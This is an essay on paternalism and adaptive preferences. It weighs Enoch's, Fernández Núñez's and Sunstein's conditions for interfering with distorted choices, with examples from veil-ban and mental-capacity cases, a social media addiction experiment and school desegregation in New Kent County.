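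Someone could accept the first three steps and still resist the last. Perhaps we owe restraint to the woman herself, as an adult with a life to lead, regardless of where each of her choices came from. Enoch replies that we don't respect someone by accepting a choice she makes only because her oppressors planted the preference behind it, and that we may respect her "precisely by refusing to play along".

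Enoch supports this with a comparison. If a friend has a slightly foolish project, we often have reason to help with it, because it is part of the life he is trying to lead. We seem to have less reason to help if he wants to do it only because of some injustice he has suffered. The comparison is plausible, but it concerns help, and withholding help needs much less justification than using force. I may refuse to lend a friend my van for many reasons that would not justify letting down his tyres. Enoch recognises that the comparison supports his conclusion without proving it.

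### What still counts against interfering

Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes a preference's protection from interference. A preference's distortion is not itself a reason to interfere with it, as Enoch insists. If the woman's community had instead left her with an unjustly formed but harmless taste in hats, nobody would be justified in correcting it.

A rough formula makes the point clearer, though Enoch does not use one and nobody can really measure these things. Let *b* be the good that interference would do her. Let *n* be the weight of nonalienation, *s* the weight of sovereignty, and *c* the practical costs, including the risk of a mistake. Interference is justified only if

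*b* > *n* + *s* + *c*.

A distortion lowers *n*, possibly to zero, but does not change *b*. It therefore changes the verdict only when *b* is larger than *s* + *c* but no larger than *n* + *s* + *c* would have been without the distortion. If the benefit is small, the woman is protected from interference however her preference arose. For those who think that nothing can outweigh an adult's right to make the final decision, *s* is larger than any possible *b*, so how a preference arose never affects the verdict.

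Much therefore depends on sovereignty, which people keep even when their preferences are distorted. Bengtson and Pedersen retell an example of Enoch's in *Affirmative Action, Paternalism, and Respect*. Enoch asks his daughter for the salt, and she refuses to pass it for the sake of his health. He knows the risks and asks again, but she still refuses. Her refusal is consistent with his deepest values, since he cares most about being there for his children, but it denies him the last word about his own body. A state that stopped a woman from becoming a man's third wife would likewise deny her the last word, on a far larger matter, even if injustice explained why she wanted to marry him.

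The largest gap in Enoch's argument is that he doesn't settle how much sovereignty should weigh when nonalienation is absent. He leaves that for later work and suggests only that we can perhaps be somewhat more lenient about what outweighs sovereignty in such cases.

Interference also raises more familiar, practical problems. Interventions often only partly succeed, and prosecuting a husband may hurt the wife whom the law is meant to help. Officials may find it hard to tell whether injustice shaped a preference, and an investigation thorough enough to find out might itself be an outrage. So it can make sense for the law to protect people's choices generally, including some that do not deserve protection. But Enoch cautions that erring on the side of leaving people alone isn't always safe.

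Enoch does not believe the state must be neutral about what counts as an injustice, for instance when liberals and members of a polygamous community disagree about how the community's girls are brought up. But he accepts that the state may have to compromise so that people can live together in peace.

The state can still have reason to act. In Enoch's view, it may owe its citizens a decent range of options, in which case it has already failed the woman by the time she decides whether to eat. Its clearest duty is to change the conditions that form distorted preferences, which it can often do without forbidding her anything.

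### Taking away the best of a person's bad options

The case for leaving people alone is much stronger when their preference is not distorted and they are only making the best of a bad situation. A woman might prefer a monogamous marriage to being a third wife, but prefer being a third wife to staying single in a community that shuns single women. Nobody offers her a monogamous marriage, so she becomes a third wife. If the state bans polygamy and changes nothing else, it moves her from her second choice to her third. Enoch calls this "adding insult to injury", because other people have already wrongly deprived her of the option she wanted, and the state now takes away the best remaining one.

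Her choice is also still her own. Enoch compares someone who ends up with the least bad option by chance with someone who chooses it, and finds a value in the second case that the first lacks. Even when people have to make important decisions about their lives under terrible conditions, it matters that they make those decisions themselves.

She can still have a complaint about her circumstances. Enoch points out that people consent to one thing rather than another. She has agreed to be a third wife rather than stay single, but not to live in a place where those are her only options. One can therefore respect her marriage and condemn the circumstances that led to it.

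Enoch concedes that fighting an oppressive system may sometimes require removing an option that is currently the best some people have. If a ban prevented women from becoming third wives, the community might eventually stop shunning single women. But the women who lose the option now may not be the ones who benefit later, and to that extent the ban is hard to defend as being for their own good.

### The insult in distrusting someone's judgement

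Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because of the attitude behind it, rather than because it stops people living as they choose. Bengtson and Pedersen describe an example from Seana Shiffrin in which someone declines to help a friend build shelves because it would be better for the friend to build them alone. In an example from Jonathan Quong, someone refuses to lend a friend £50 because they believe the friend would spend it on heroin. Neither friend has a right to the help or the money, yet both refusals seem paternalistic.

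If so, the fault must lie in the reason for refusing. There would be nothing disrespectful about keeping the £50 to spend on oneself, or about not wanting to pay for anyone's heroin. The lender goes wrong by putting his own judgement in place of his friend's on a matter that is the friend's to judge. (These cases stretch the definition of paternalism used so far, since a refusal to help hardly interferes with a choice. But if a mere refusal can be insulting, compulsion for the same reason is presumably worse.)

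Bengtson and Pedersen apply this objection to affirmative action, which many of its intended beneficiaries oppose. They cite a 2022 Pew Research Center poll in which 59 percent of black adults and 68 percent of Hispanic adults in the United States said race or ethnicity should not be a factor in college admissions. They also imagine a woman who wants a management job only if she would have got it without a gender quota. A quota introduced for her benefit denies her the chance to compete on those terms, which they agree is disrespectful.

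They then argue that doing nothing can be disrespectful too. In their view, people have "strong interests" as persons, such as equal opportunity, whatever their preferences. Ignoring such an interest when one could easily protect it treats the person as if they mattered less. They say the same of an onlooker who lets someone walk onto a dilapidated bridge, even if the walker is acting voluntarily. This goes well beyond soft paternalism. It also makes respect much less useful as a guide. If we can disrespect people both by stopping them and by not stopping them, we have to decide which form of disrespect is worse, and that looks like the old conflict between autonomy and well-being.

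Bengtson and Pedersen's reply about adaptive preferences is more useful here. Suppose a woman opposes quotas because she grew up in a society where men led and came to believe that a woman does not deserve a post she could not have won without help. If Enoch is right, her opposition is not fully her own. Bengtson and Pedersen conclude that a quota would then offend against her sovereignty but not her nonalienation, so it would still disrespect her, though less.

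This works against the complaint that paternalists impose alien values, but I doubt it works as well against the complaint that they distrust people's judgement. Telling someone that her oppressors put a preference in her head questions her standing to decide, whereas telling her that she has misjudged her interests questions only one decision. Enoch denies that this is an insult, and adds that philosophers are only looking for the truth and need not announce it to anyone. But legislators do have to announce it, at least if they are honest about why they are passing the law.

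A quota is also a mild interference, because nobody has to apply for the job. Compulsion would leave the woman no way to act on her own view, so more disrespect would remain even if the distortion reduced it by the same amount in both cases.

### What a positive case requires

If a distortion supplies no reason to interfere, the reason has to come from somewhere else. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, sets out four conditions that he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. His subject is the adult who is competent in general but whose judgement may have failed on a particular matter. The state may interfere with such a person for their own good if and only if:

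1. Well-being outweighs autonomy when someone weighs the two correctly.
2. The person's deliberation suffers from a deficit of rationality that is damaging enough.
3. The intervention fits the person's own motivations, and especially their most basic interests.
4. The reasons for this particular intervention outweigh the reasons against it, including its invasiveness, its cost and the chance that it will not work.

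The deficits Fernández Núñez has in mind include weakness of will, as in severe addiction; self-deception or wishful thinking; mistakes about risk; and failures to give an interest the weight the person would give it on calmer reflection. Basic interests are those with special importance in the person's plans or self-image, along with goods that almost any plan requires. He uses these interests to work out whether someone would consent to an intervention if they were thinking clearly.

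His main example is a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. The law protects riders from death or serious injury, but it deprives them of the wind in their faces, a cooler head and the freedom to decide. He thinks protecting riders' well-being clearly matters more, particularly since a helmet is a small imposition and no milder measure would protect them equally well. The law is also effective and cheap, and riders' basic interests are easy to identify because almost all their plans depend on staying alive.

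That leaves the deficit of rationality. Fernández Núñez imagines a rider travelling at 60 kilometres an hour on a road with some other traffic. If she thinks an accident is extremely unlikely, she has misjudged the risk, perhaps through wishful thinking. If she has never considered the risk, she has been irresponsible. These are ordinary failures, and correcting them comes close to soft paternalism.

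But some riders know the figures and still prefer to feel the wind. Fernández Núñez considers this irrational as well, either because no rational plan of life could include such a risk or because few people would accept it after thinking it over. Neither reason is convincing. Mountaineers accept serious risks for an experience, and we can learn little about this rider from what most people would choose. If an unusual ranking of values counts as a deficit, the condition no longer protects people who think clearly and disagree with the majority.

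He reaches a different verdict about a rider who goes without a helmet because she wants to die. If her wish is stable, informed, reflective and free from pressure, he holds that her autonomy makes interference unjustified. A considered wish to die then gets more protection than a considered love of the open air, which is strange. The best explanation is that the rider who loves the open air also wants to live, so the state can appeal to something she already cares about. But wanting to live does not commit anyone to avoiding every risk of death.

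### How these conditions differ from Sunstein's

Sunstein requires certainty that the preference is distorted. Fernández Núñez requires a damaging deficit of rationality, and the diagnosis must be careful but need not be certain. The two conditions also apply to different people. The employees who never thought of running their firm may be reasoning well from a narrow range of ideas, so a lack of options may have shaped their preference without any obvious fault in their reasoning. The rider without a helmet is the reverse case. Helmets are widely available, so she has not adapted to going without one, and a helmet law would fail Sunstein's test for that reason alone.

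Sunstein also requires that milder measures be unworkable. Fernández Núñez instead weighs a measure's invasiveness as one factor among others. He compares three ways to improve people's diets: banning all foods not on an official list, taxing those foods heavily, and encouraging shops to put healthy food at eye level. If placing healthy food at eye level worked moderately well, Sunstein's condition would rule out the ban, whereas Fernández Núñez could in principle still allow it if the extra benefit were large enough. In practice he would probably reject it, since he thinks adults' freedom to choose what they eat generally outweighs the benefit to their health.

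He has no equivalent of Sunstein's requirement that the preference can change quickly, and he doesn't need one. The rider, like Mill's walker at the bridge, already wants to stay alive, even if she never comes to like helmets.

Fernández Núñez asks what people would agree to if they were thinking clearly, whereas Sunstein asks whether they will be glad in the end. Fernández Núñez worries about interventions that produce the approval that is supposed to justify them, as brainwashing does. He opens his article with a passage in which John Rawls warns against assaulting people's convictions merely because doing so offers the prospect of "securing consent later on". Fernández Núñez's test avoids this problem, but it relies on consent that nobody has given. He therefore looks for evidence in the person's present life, such as torment over a decision or regret about the options not taken.

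Sunstein has no separate condition about how much is at stake. A trivial preference could meet his conditions if it were certainly distorted, hard to change by milder means, quick to change under compulsion and happily abandoned. If Enoch is right that distortion gives no reason to interfere, this omission is serious, and it makes sense to add the requirement that well-being outweigh autonomy.

The woman who wholeheartedly goes hungry remains the hardest case. She feels no torment or regret, so nothing in her present life suggests that she would consent to being fed. Fernández Núñez admits that his model cannot deal with people who fail to recognise almost any of their basic interests, such as those who have been brainwashed. He could say that food is among her basic interests whatever she feels, because it serves any plan she might have. But then her own motivations would play no part in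 the justification, and the state would be acting on an outsider's view of what is good for her.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Laws that look paternalistic often have another justification. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit of ten hours a day and sixty a week on the work of bakers, objecting that bakers were "in no sense wards of the State". Fernández Núñez thinks the limit was justified because it protected bakers who did not want the extra work from having to compete with those who did. This justification does not assume that bakers are bad at judging their own interests.

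His other example is Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who earned his living by being thrown, with safety precautions, to entertain an audience. French towns banned the show, and the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the bans on grounds of human dignity. Fernández Núñez regards this as moralism and perfectionism in disguise, meaning that the authorities enforced a moral standard and a personal ideal that Wackenheim did not share. Wackenheim also had few other jobs open to him, so the bans may well have taken away the best of his bad options.

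In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered another French ban, this one on concealing one's face in public. The applicant, a practising Muslim, sometimes wore a burqa and niqab. She said she wore them by choice, and she did not insist on wearing them everywhere. Under the ban, which took effect in April 2011, she risked a fine of up to 150 euros, a compulsory citizenship course, or both. She argued that it violated her rights to private life and religious freedom.

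France defended the ban partly on grounds of gender equality, but the Court rejected this argument. It held that a state could not invoke gender equality to ban a practice that women such as the applicant defended in exercising their rights, unless one supposed that people could be protected from exercising their own fundamental rights. It also rejected human dignity as a ground for a blanket ban. Trispiotis, in *Gender Equality and the Scope of Religious Freedom*, calls the ruling on equality a significant shift. Yeginsu and Elliott point out that in earlier cases about Islamic headscarves, the Court had said that wearing one was hard to reconcile with a message of equality.

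The Court did not ask whether the applicant's preference was distorted. In Enoch's terms, it protected her sovereignty without examining her nonalienation, which spared her an inquiry into her upbringing. But the ruling is narrow. It concerned practices that fall under fundamental rights, and the Court noted that France's main aim had not been to protect women from being forced to wear the veil. A law with that main aim would raise a different question. It would also carry a practical danger, because a ban may keep a woman at home if her family lets her go out only when she is veiled.

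The applicant still lost, by fifteen votes to two. The Court found that public safety could not justify the ban, since officials could ask people to show their faces when there was a particular risk. But it accepted that France could protect the conditions of "living together", reasoning that a hidden face is a barrier to other people and affects their right to a social life in shared spaces. It acknowledged that a blanket ban might seem excessive when only about 1,900 women in a population of about 65 million wore the full veil. It still gave France wide discretion on what it called a choice of society.

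This ground attracted strong criticism. Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog about the Court, noted that the judges had called "living together" flexible and open to abuse, and had promised to examine the ban carefully for that reason. It argued that they then excused themselves from doing so, and asked what would stop a government from using the same idea to clear Roma people from the streets. According to Ferschtman and Birchall, in *Case Watch*, the dissenting opinion also said the concept seemed "far-fetched".

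The women concerned were affected in much the same way whichever ground for the ban succeeded. Even if a government may not ban the veil for their own good, it can ban it for the comfort of others, without having to show that the women's preference is distorted or that they will ever be glad of the ban.

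## How a distortion can be established

France could defend its ban without proving anything about why women wore the veil, because the argument that succeeded concerned other people. A government that compels people for their own good has more to prove, because Sunstein's first condition requires certainty that their preference is distorted. If the suspected cause is a lack of options, the government must show that the person would have wanted something else had another option been open, and that not having that option caused their present preference.

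One of these claims can be true when the other is false. Suppose the woman who goes hungry for her family would have fasted anyway, out of a religious devotion that did not come from her community's view of wives. Her upbringing and her devotion were each enough to produce the preference, so she would eat just as little in a fairer place. Enoch thinks a preference with two sufficient causes may still be autonomous. Or suppose an employee who is indifferent to having a vote in his firm would want one if it were offered, but only because his colleagues would then badger him into it. His present indifference may still be the sounder attitude.

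Sunstein raises two difficulties in proving that a preference is distorted. First, some people want things because they are unavailable, so closing an option can strengthen the desire for it as well as weaken it. An employee who campaigns for a vote, for example, might lose interest after a month of committee meetings. Second, the cause of a preference is hard to identify. People often can't say why they lost interest in something, and an official knows even less about their past than they do.

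### Four possible tests

The obvious test is to give people the option and see whether they use it. If a firm gives its employees a vote and most of them use it, their earlier silence was probably a poor guide to what they would want. But some of them may have wanted a vote all along and seen no point in asking, in which case their preference never adapted to not having one. Turnout can also be misleadingly high because voting is new, or low because employees are used to going without it. It helps to ask them beforehand what they would do if they had the option, though asking may give them the idea.

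Another test is to compare people who have the option with people who don't. Ordinary comparisons are unreliable because people who want a say at work may seek out firms that offer one. Random assignment would solve that problem, but it wouldn't identify the people whose preferences are distorted. Suppose researchers randomly choose which firms offer a vote, and some years later 50 percent of workers in those firms want one, compared with 30 percent in the other firms. These figures don't show which of the indifferent 70 percent in the firms without a vote would want one if they had it.

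If nobody wants a vote merely because it is unavailable, 20 out of every 70 indifferent workers, or about 29 percent, would want one if it were available. But if all of the 30 percent who want a vote want it only because they can't have it, then everyone who would want a vote if it were available must come from the indifferent group, and the share rises to 50 out of every 70, or about 71 percent. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases. Sunstein's first difficulty therefore makes the second one worse, and even a perfect experiment would leave an official far from certain about any particular worker.

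A trial period gives better evidence about individuals, because someone who has lived with both arrangements can compare them. But living with an arrangement can also change what a person wants, so it is not obvious how long a trial should last. After a month, a worker may still be enjoying the novelty of self-management, and after five years he may have adapted to it as thoroughly as he once adapted to taking orders.

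The remaining test is whether a preference stays stable over time. Fernández Núñez, following the legal philosopher Maniaci, holds that even someone generally opposed to paternalism may defer only to desires that are stable, informed, sufficiently rational and free from coercion. Requiring stability makes sense for moods and cravings. If someone wants to die every night and wants to live every morning, it would be a mistake to treat the night-time wish as final. But a preference that adapted to a lack of options may last as long as the lack does, so the woman who goes hungry would easily pass the test. A woman who had just begun to doubt her community's rules would fail it, though she may be thinking more clearly.

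### What people choose for their future selves

Addiction is easier to study than adaptation because researchers can observe both preferences in the same person, one when planning ahead and the other when tempted. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used this to measure how much people overuse social media by their own standards. They define addiction as the combination of habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later, and a self-control problem, in which people use more of something than they would have chosen in advance.

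They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020, and analysed the results for 1,933 of them. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. They offered a quarter of participants money to cut down for three weeks, equivalent to $2.50 for every hour saved. They also gave 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on particular apps. Setting limits was optional, but most of those who set one could not immediately extend it when their time ran out.

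| | Payment for cutting down | Self-chosen limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction while in force | 56 minutes a day (39 percent) | 22 minutes a day (16 percent), averaged over 12 weeks |
| What happened later | Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that | 78 percent kept limits tight enough to restrict their use into the final weeks |
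| Main evidence it provides | Habit formation | Self-control problems |

The payment results alone do not reveal a distortion, since people will give up many things they sensibly enjoy if paid enough. The limits are better evidence because participants restricted themselves without being paid. On average, they were even willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Participants who received neither treatment also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, although the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

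From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, because the estimate includes the effect of habit. Using the apps less today weakens the habit, which reduces use tomorrow, and so on. In the simpler version of their model, the long-run effect *D* works out as

*D* = *L* / (1 − *λρ*/(1 − *ρ*)).

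Here *L* is the immediate effect of the limits, 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The parameter *λ*, about 1.15, measures how strongly accumulated past use raises present use, and *ρ*, about 0.299, governs how much of that accumulated use carries over from one three-week period to the next. The denominator is about 0.51, so dividing by it roughly doubles the immediate effect.

The 48 minutes are therefore a prediction that depends on the model's assumptions, such as that the limits remove all temptation. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried produce a larger estimate. But the model also predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as habits weaken, whereas in the experiment it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that participants may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. Either way, the 16 percent reduction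 is much better established than the 31 percent estimate. About half of the time that the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone.

It is also somewhat unclear what people's use of the limits shows. Earlier research found that people sometimes accept restrictions to please the experimenter, or without thinking much about it. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that those who set tighter limits also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. That is a good reply, but some doubt remains because the surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and only 5 percent of people in the initial sample had been using any app to limit their phone use. The experiment may have revealed a wish that people had no good way to act on, or the guidance may have helped create it. Offering employees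 an option and watching what they do would raise the same problem.

People also differ widely from the averages. At the start, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants (26 percent in the earlier paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A compulsory limit based on the average would restrict many people who have almost nothing to correct.

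Even for people who overuse social media, the measured benefits of cutting down are modest. The payment improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The brief also reports a 2025 study by Allcott and others in which people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index. These were short interventions with adults, and social media has changed since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos, so the figures may not hold for teenagers or today's apps.

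Some unwanted use comes from a forced trade-off rather than weak self-control. The brief cites work by Bursztyn and others (2025) on users who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends. Such a person may complain about the app every day and still open it, just as an addict would, but a compulsory limit for that user alone would take away their best available option.

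The same problem arises when courts judge a product instead of its user. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues warn that addictive features are hard to distinguish from merely engaging ones, since both increase the time people spend. They propose asking whether users would choose in advance not to have the feature. This test needs no theory of a good life, but it assumes that people's plans have more authority than their impulses. That is usually reasonable, but if someone plans every hour for work and regrets every evening with friends, their plans may be distorted.

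### Why an unwise choice proves nothing by itself

English law forbids treating a foolish choice as proof in itself that something is wrong with the chooser. The UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires everyone to assume that a person can make their own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision", or before taking all practicable steps to help them decide.

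A person lacks capacity under the Act if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Courts decide this on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity must be more likely than not. This is far lower than Sunstein's standard of certainty, but the Act applies it to something easier to examine. An assessor can talk to a patient about what a treatment involves, without working out what the patient would have wanted after a different childhood.

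A 2015 case shows how much the rule protects. A woman known as C had suffered kidney failure after a suicide attempt and refused to continue dialysis. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The “socialite” who rejected life saving treatment* (2015), the hospital argued that her refusal showed a state of mind that made her incapable of deciding. Extracts in Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015) record that C feared growing old, having fewer possessions and losing "her sparkle", and that these fears outweighed the prospect of continued life for her. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald accepted that her decision could be called unwise, but found that the hospital had not proved incapacity.

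The hospital's argument was dangerous because, if refusing good advice were enough to prove incapacity, patients would have the right to decide only when they agreed with their doctors. The word "merely" still allows a strange decision to prompt an inquiry into whether the person has understood the facts. But to establish incapacity, that inquiry has to find a fault in how the person is deciding, and giving more weight to glamour than most people would is not such a fault.

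The rule does not apply to most distorted preferences. The woman who goes hungry can understand what hunger does to her, remember it, weigh it against her duties as she sees them and communicate her decision. She has no impairment of the mind or brain. The employees who never thought of running their firm would also pass the Act's test. Even someone certain that injustice had shaped these preferences would have no case under the Act for overriding them. Closing this apparent gap in the law would require courts to judge people's upbringings, and the available tests are not good enough for that.

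### When most of the people a test flags are fine

Even a much better test than any of those above could be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a distorted preference, and the test catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 80 people correctly, along with 90 of the 900 people whose preferences are sound, so about 53 percent of the 170 people flagged would be flagged by mistake.

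A positive result from this test would not meet the balance of probabilities, let alone a requirement of certainty. Sound preferences are nine times as common as distorted ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than correct diagnoses. For 95 percent of positive results to be correct while the test still catches 80 distorted cases, it could wrongly flag only 4 of the 900 people with sound preferences.

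Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent. Applied to the 170 people flagged the first time, a second round would flag 64 people correctly and 9 wrongly. About 88 percent of those flagged twice would then have the distortion, but the two rounds together would miss 36 of the 100 people who have it. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though. If the first interviewer mistook C's love of glamour for a disorder, a second interviewer with the same outlook probably would too.

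The result also depends heavily on how common the distortion is. If 500 of the 1,000 people had it, the same test would flag 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so only 11 percent of the flags would be mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to rely more on a test when independent evidence shows that a distortion is widespread. But officials can easily substitute prejudice for that evidence. Someone who assumes that most disabled people have merely adapted to misfortune will find that almost any test confirms it. The Act guards against this by forbidding anyone to establish incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

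The problem is harder to avoid with laws because they apply to whole categories of people. Fernández Núñez acknowledges that legislators rely on generalisations that have exceptions. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can talk to the patient again, but a statute compels all 170 people, or more often all 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to an algorithm that infers what its users really want.

### Who has to prove it

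These errors are a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. Fernández Núñez uses the term "problem of diagnosis" for the task of establishing what kind of incapacity a person has and how far it extends. He presumes that adults are rational and would examine their competence only when something suggests a deficit. Without such a presumption, people would have to prove that their preferences were sound, which seems hard to do because almost everyone grew up with some options closed and can't know what they would otherwise have wanted.

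How strong the proof should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly compelling someone is as bad as wrongly leaving them alone, an official should interfere once a distortion is more likely than not. If wrongly compelling them is nine times as bad, the official should be at least 90 percent sure. Sunstein's requirement of certainty makes sense only if wrongly compelling someone is enormously worse than wrongly leaving them alone, and that may not always be true.

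Enoch cautions that leaving people alone is not always the safe choice. Suppose officials are 80 percent sure that a woman is starving herself only because her community has taught her that she deserves no food. If they wait for certainty, she may die. If they feed her against her will and are mistaken about her reasons, they commit a serious wrong, but she will still be alive, able to object and to stop eating again.

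English experience supports the worry. A House of Lords committee reviewed the Mental Capacity Act in 2014 and found that people widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The House of Lords Report 2*, health and social services sometimes used it, mistakenly or deliberately, to justify not intervening, which left people neglected. The presumption is meant to protect people from officials by settling what to conclude when the evidence is insufficient, but it does not excuse officials from looking for evidence.

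The Act also allows for cases in which the evidence can't arrive in time. Under certain conditions, carers may restrict a person's liberty to provide life-sustaining treatment while a court decides what they may do. The hospital still has to prove its case, but the patient stays alive in the meantime. This works because a court can settle the matter fairly soon and the treatment can then stop. It would be much harder to justify forcing the woman to eat for years while experts argued about her childhood.

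## When milder remedies have failed

Even if officials could prove that a preference is distorted, Sunstein's second condition would rule out compulsion unless milder measures were unworkable. The case of the employees who never thought of running their firm does not yet meet this condition, because the firm could offer them a vote. The case would be harder if the firm had made that offer and hardly anyone had taken it up.

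### From information to compulsion

The table lists six ways of responding to a distorted preference, in rough order from the mildest to the most intrusive.

| Remedy | What it might mean for the employees | Why their indifference might survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A talk by people who work in a self-managed firm | People seldom attend talks on things that don't interest them |
| Opening the option | A right to elect managers if enough employees ask for it | Somebody has to ask |
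| Defaults and other nudges | The firm registers everyone to vote unless they opt out | Some will opt out, and others will ignore the ballot |
| Delay | An employee who opts out has a month to reconsider | A month without any new experience changes little |
| Taxes | An employee who opts out pays a fee | Some will pay it, and others will vote only to avoid it |
| Making the option exclusive | Every firm must be self-managed, and every employee must take part | People may take part for years without coming to value it |

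All but the last leave the choice with the person, though a tax does so only for people who can afford it. The order is rough because a measure's details can matter more than its type. A fee of a few pence intrudes less than a two-year wait, and an unnoticed default may steer more people than a widely resented tax.

Officials also don't have to try every remedy in turn, since different distortions call for different remedies. Information helps people who have made a mistake, and a delay, like the one some apps impose before they open, helps people whose impulse will soon pass. An adaptive preference may involve neither a mistake nor a passing impulse. If a lack of options caused it, the natural remedy is to provide the missing options.

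Sunstein's 1986 article explains why making an option available can fail. People who learned from deprivation not to value something may remain indifferent to it even after the deprivation ends. An employee who has never wanted a vote has no reason to go to the first meeting, and so misses the experience that might change their mind.

People may also leave an option unused because nobody wants to go first. One employee who demands an election will achieve little and may annoy the manager, whereas forty could change how the firm works. All forty may want the election and still wait for each other, and their silence would look like indifference. The firm could address this by promising to hold an election once forty people had signed up in confidence.

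### Freedom of choice in New Kent County

Sunstein's main example is school desegregation in the American South. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, and a year later it told school boards to move to a nonracial system. Many boards eventually responded by letting pupils choose their school. In *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968), the Court considered whether that was enough.

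New Kent is a rural county in eastern Virginia. At the time, about half of its 4,500 people were Black, and Black and white families lived throughout the county. It had two schools, each combining elementary and high school grades. The New Kent school, in the east, had about 550 pupils, all white, and the George W. Watkins school, in the west, had about 740, all Black. The county ran 21 buses on overlapping routes to keep the children apart.

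A 1956 Virginia law kept pupils in their current schools unless they applied to a state board for a transfer. By September 1964, nobody in New Kent had applied to a school for the other race. But Black parents had repeatedly petitioned the local school board for a desegregation plan, and in March 1965 some of them sued. That August the local board adopted a "freedom-of-choice" plan to keep its federal funding. Pupils entering first or eighth grade had to choose a school. Everyone else could choose each year, and those who made no choice stayed where they were.

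Greenberg, Nabrit and colleagues (1967), in *Brief for the Petitioners*, set out the results on behalf of the families:

| School year | Black pupils at New Kent | White pupils at Watkins |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 (before the plan) | 0 | 0 |
| 1965–66 | 35 | 0 |
| 1966–67 | 111 | 0 |
| 1967–68 | 115 | 0 |

In the last of these years, 85 percent of the county's Black pupils still attended Watkins, and the number who had left was barely growing. The Court counted three years of operation, while the families' lawyers dated the plan's start to 1966. They probably differed because the plan covered only seven of the twelve grades in its first year.

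The U.S. Supreme Court held that the plan was not sufficient. The board had to produce one that "promises realistically to work now", and the local federal court had to supervise it until segregation was completely gone. The justices did not forbid freedom of choice everywhere, but they said it was unacceptable where other available methods, such as attendance zones, would work faster and better. According to DocsTeach, a website of historical documents for teachers, New Kent then sent all pupils in grades 1 to 6 to the former Watkins building and all those in grades 7 to 12 to the other. Because each grade now had only one school, pupils could no longer choose between the two.

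The justices in *Green* assigned the burden of justification differently from Sunstein, although the case looks like his sequence, in which a government opens an option, finds that few people take it up, and turns to compulsion. Sunstein requires anyone who wants compulsion to show that milder measures are unworkable, whereas the justices placed a "heavy burden" on the board to explain why it preferred a less effective method.

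### Why most pupils stayed at Watkins

The enrolment figures do not show why so few pupils moved. Greenberg and colleagues offered two explanations, one of which is close to adaptation. They argued that people who had grown up under segregation, "schooled in the ways of subservience", would naturally leave their children in the same schools when finally asked to choose.

Their other explanation was fear, and they cited reports by the US Commission on Civil Rights about what had happened to Black families elsewhere in the South who chose white schools. In one North Carolina county, someone fired shots at a couple's home. In Georgia, a landlord told a father to move out by Saturday. In another North Carolina county, Black families made fewer requests for white schools each year, and a federal court attributed this to the hostility around them.

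The extent of fear in New Kent is harder to establish. In *Bowman v. County School Board of Charles City County*, a companion case in a federal appeals court, Haynsworth (1967) noted that the plaintiffs had conceded that their choice was "unrestricted and unencumbered". The school boards' lawyers said that race relations in both counties were good. Judge Simon Sobeloff, who disagreed with Haynsworth about whether the plans were adequate, answered that fear of incidents could deter parents even if none occurred. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the Commission's findings about fear and said that it neither adopted nor rejected them.

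If the parents had to give up a better school because they feared for their family's safety, their preferences had not adapted. They needed protection so that they could choose the school they wanted. Compulsion can provide some of that protection, since a landlord has less excuse to punish a tenant for a choice the tenant did not make. But this justifies compulsion as a way of giving parents what they already want, rather than as a way of overriding a distorted preference.

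Some families may also have stayed through inertia, because the board's default kept pupils at their current school. Sobeloff pointed out that the federal appeals court for the Deep South required every pupil to make a choice each year, and sent those who didn't to the school nearest their home. In New Kent, where Black and white families lived side by side, that default would have sent many children of both races to a different school. So at least one milder remedy remained untried, though it might well have failed because white parents could have opted out. Watkins had 28 pupils per teacher, compared with 22 at New Kent, and no white family had ever chosen it.

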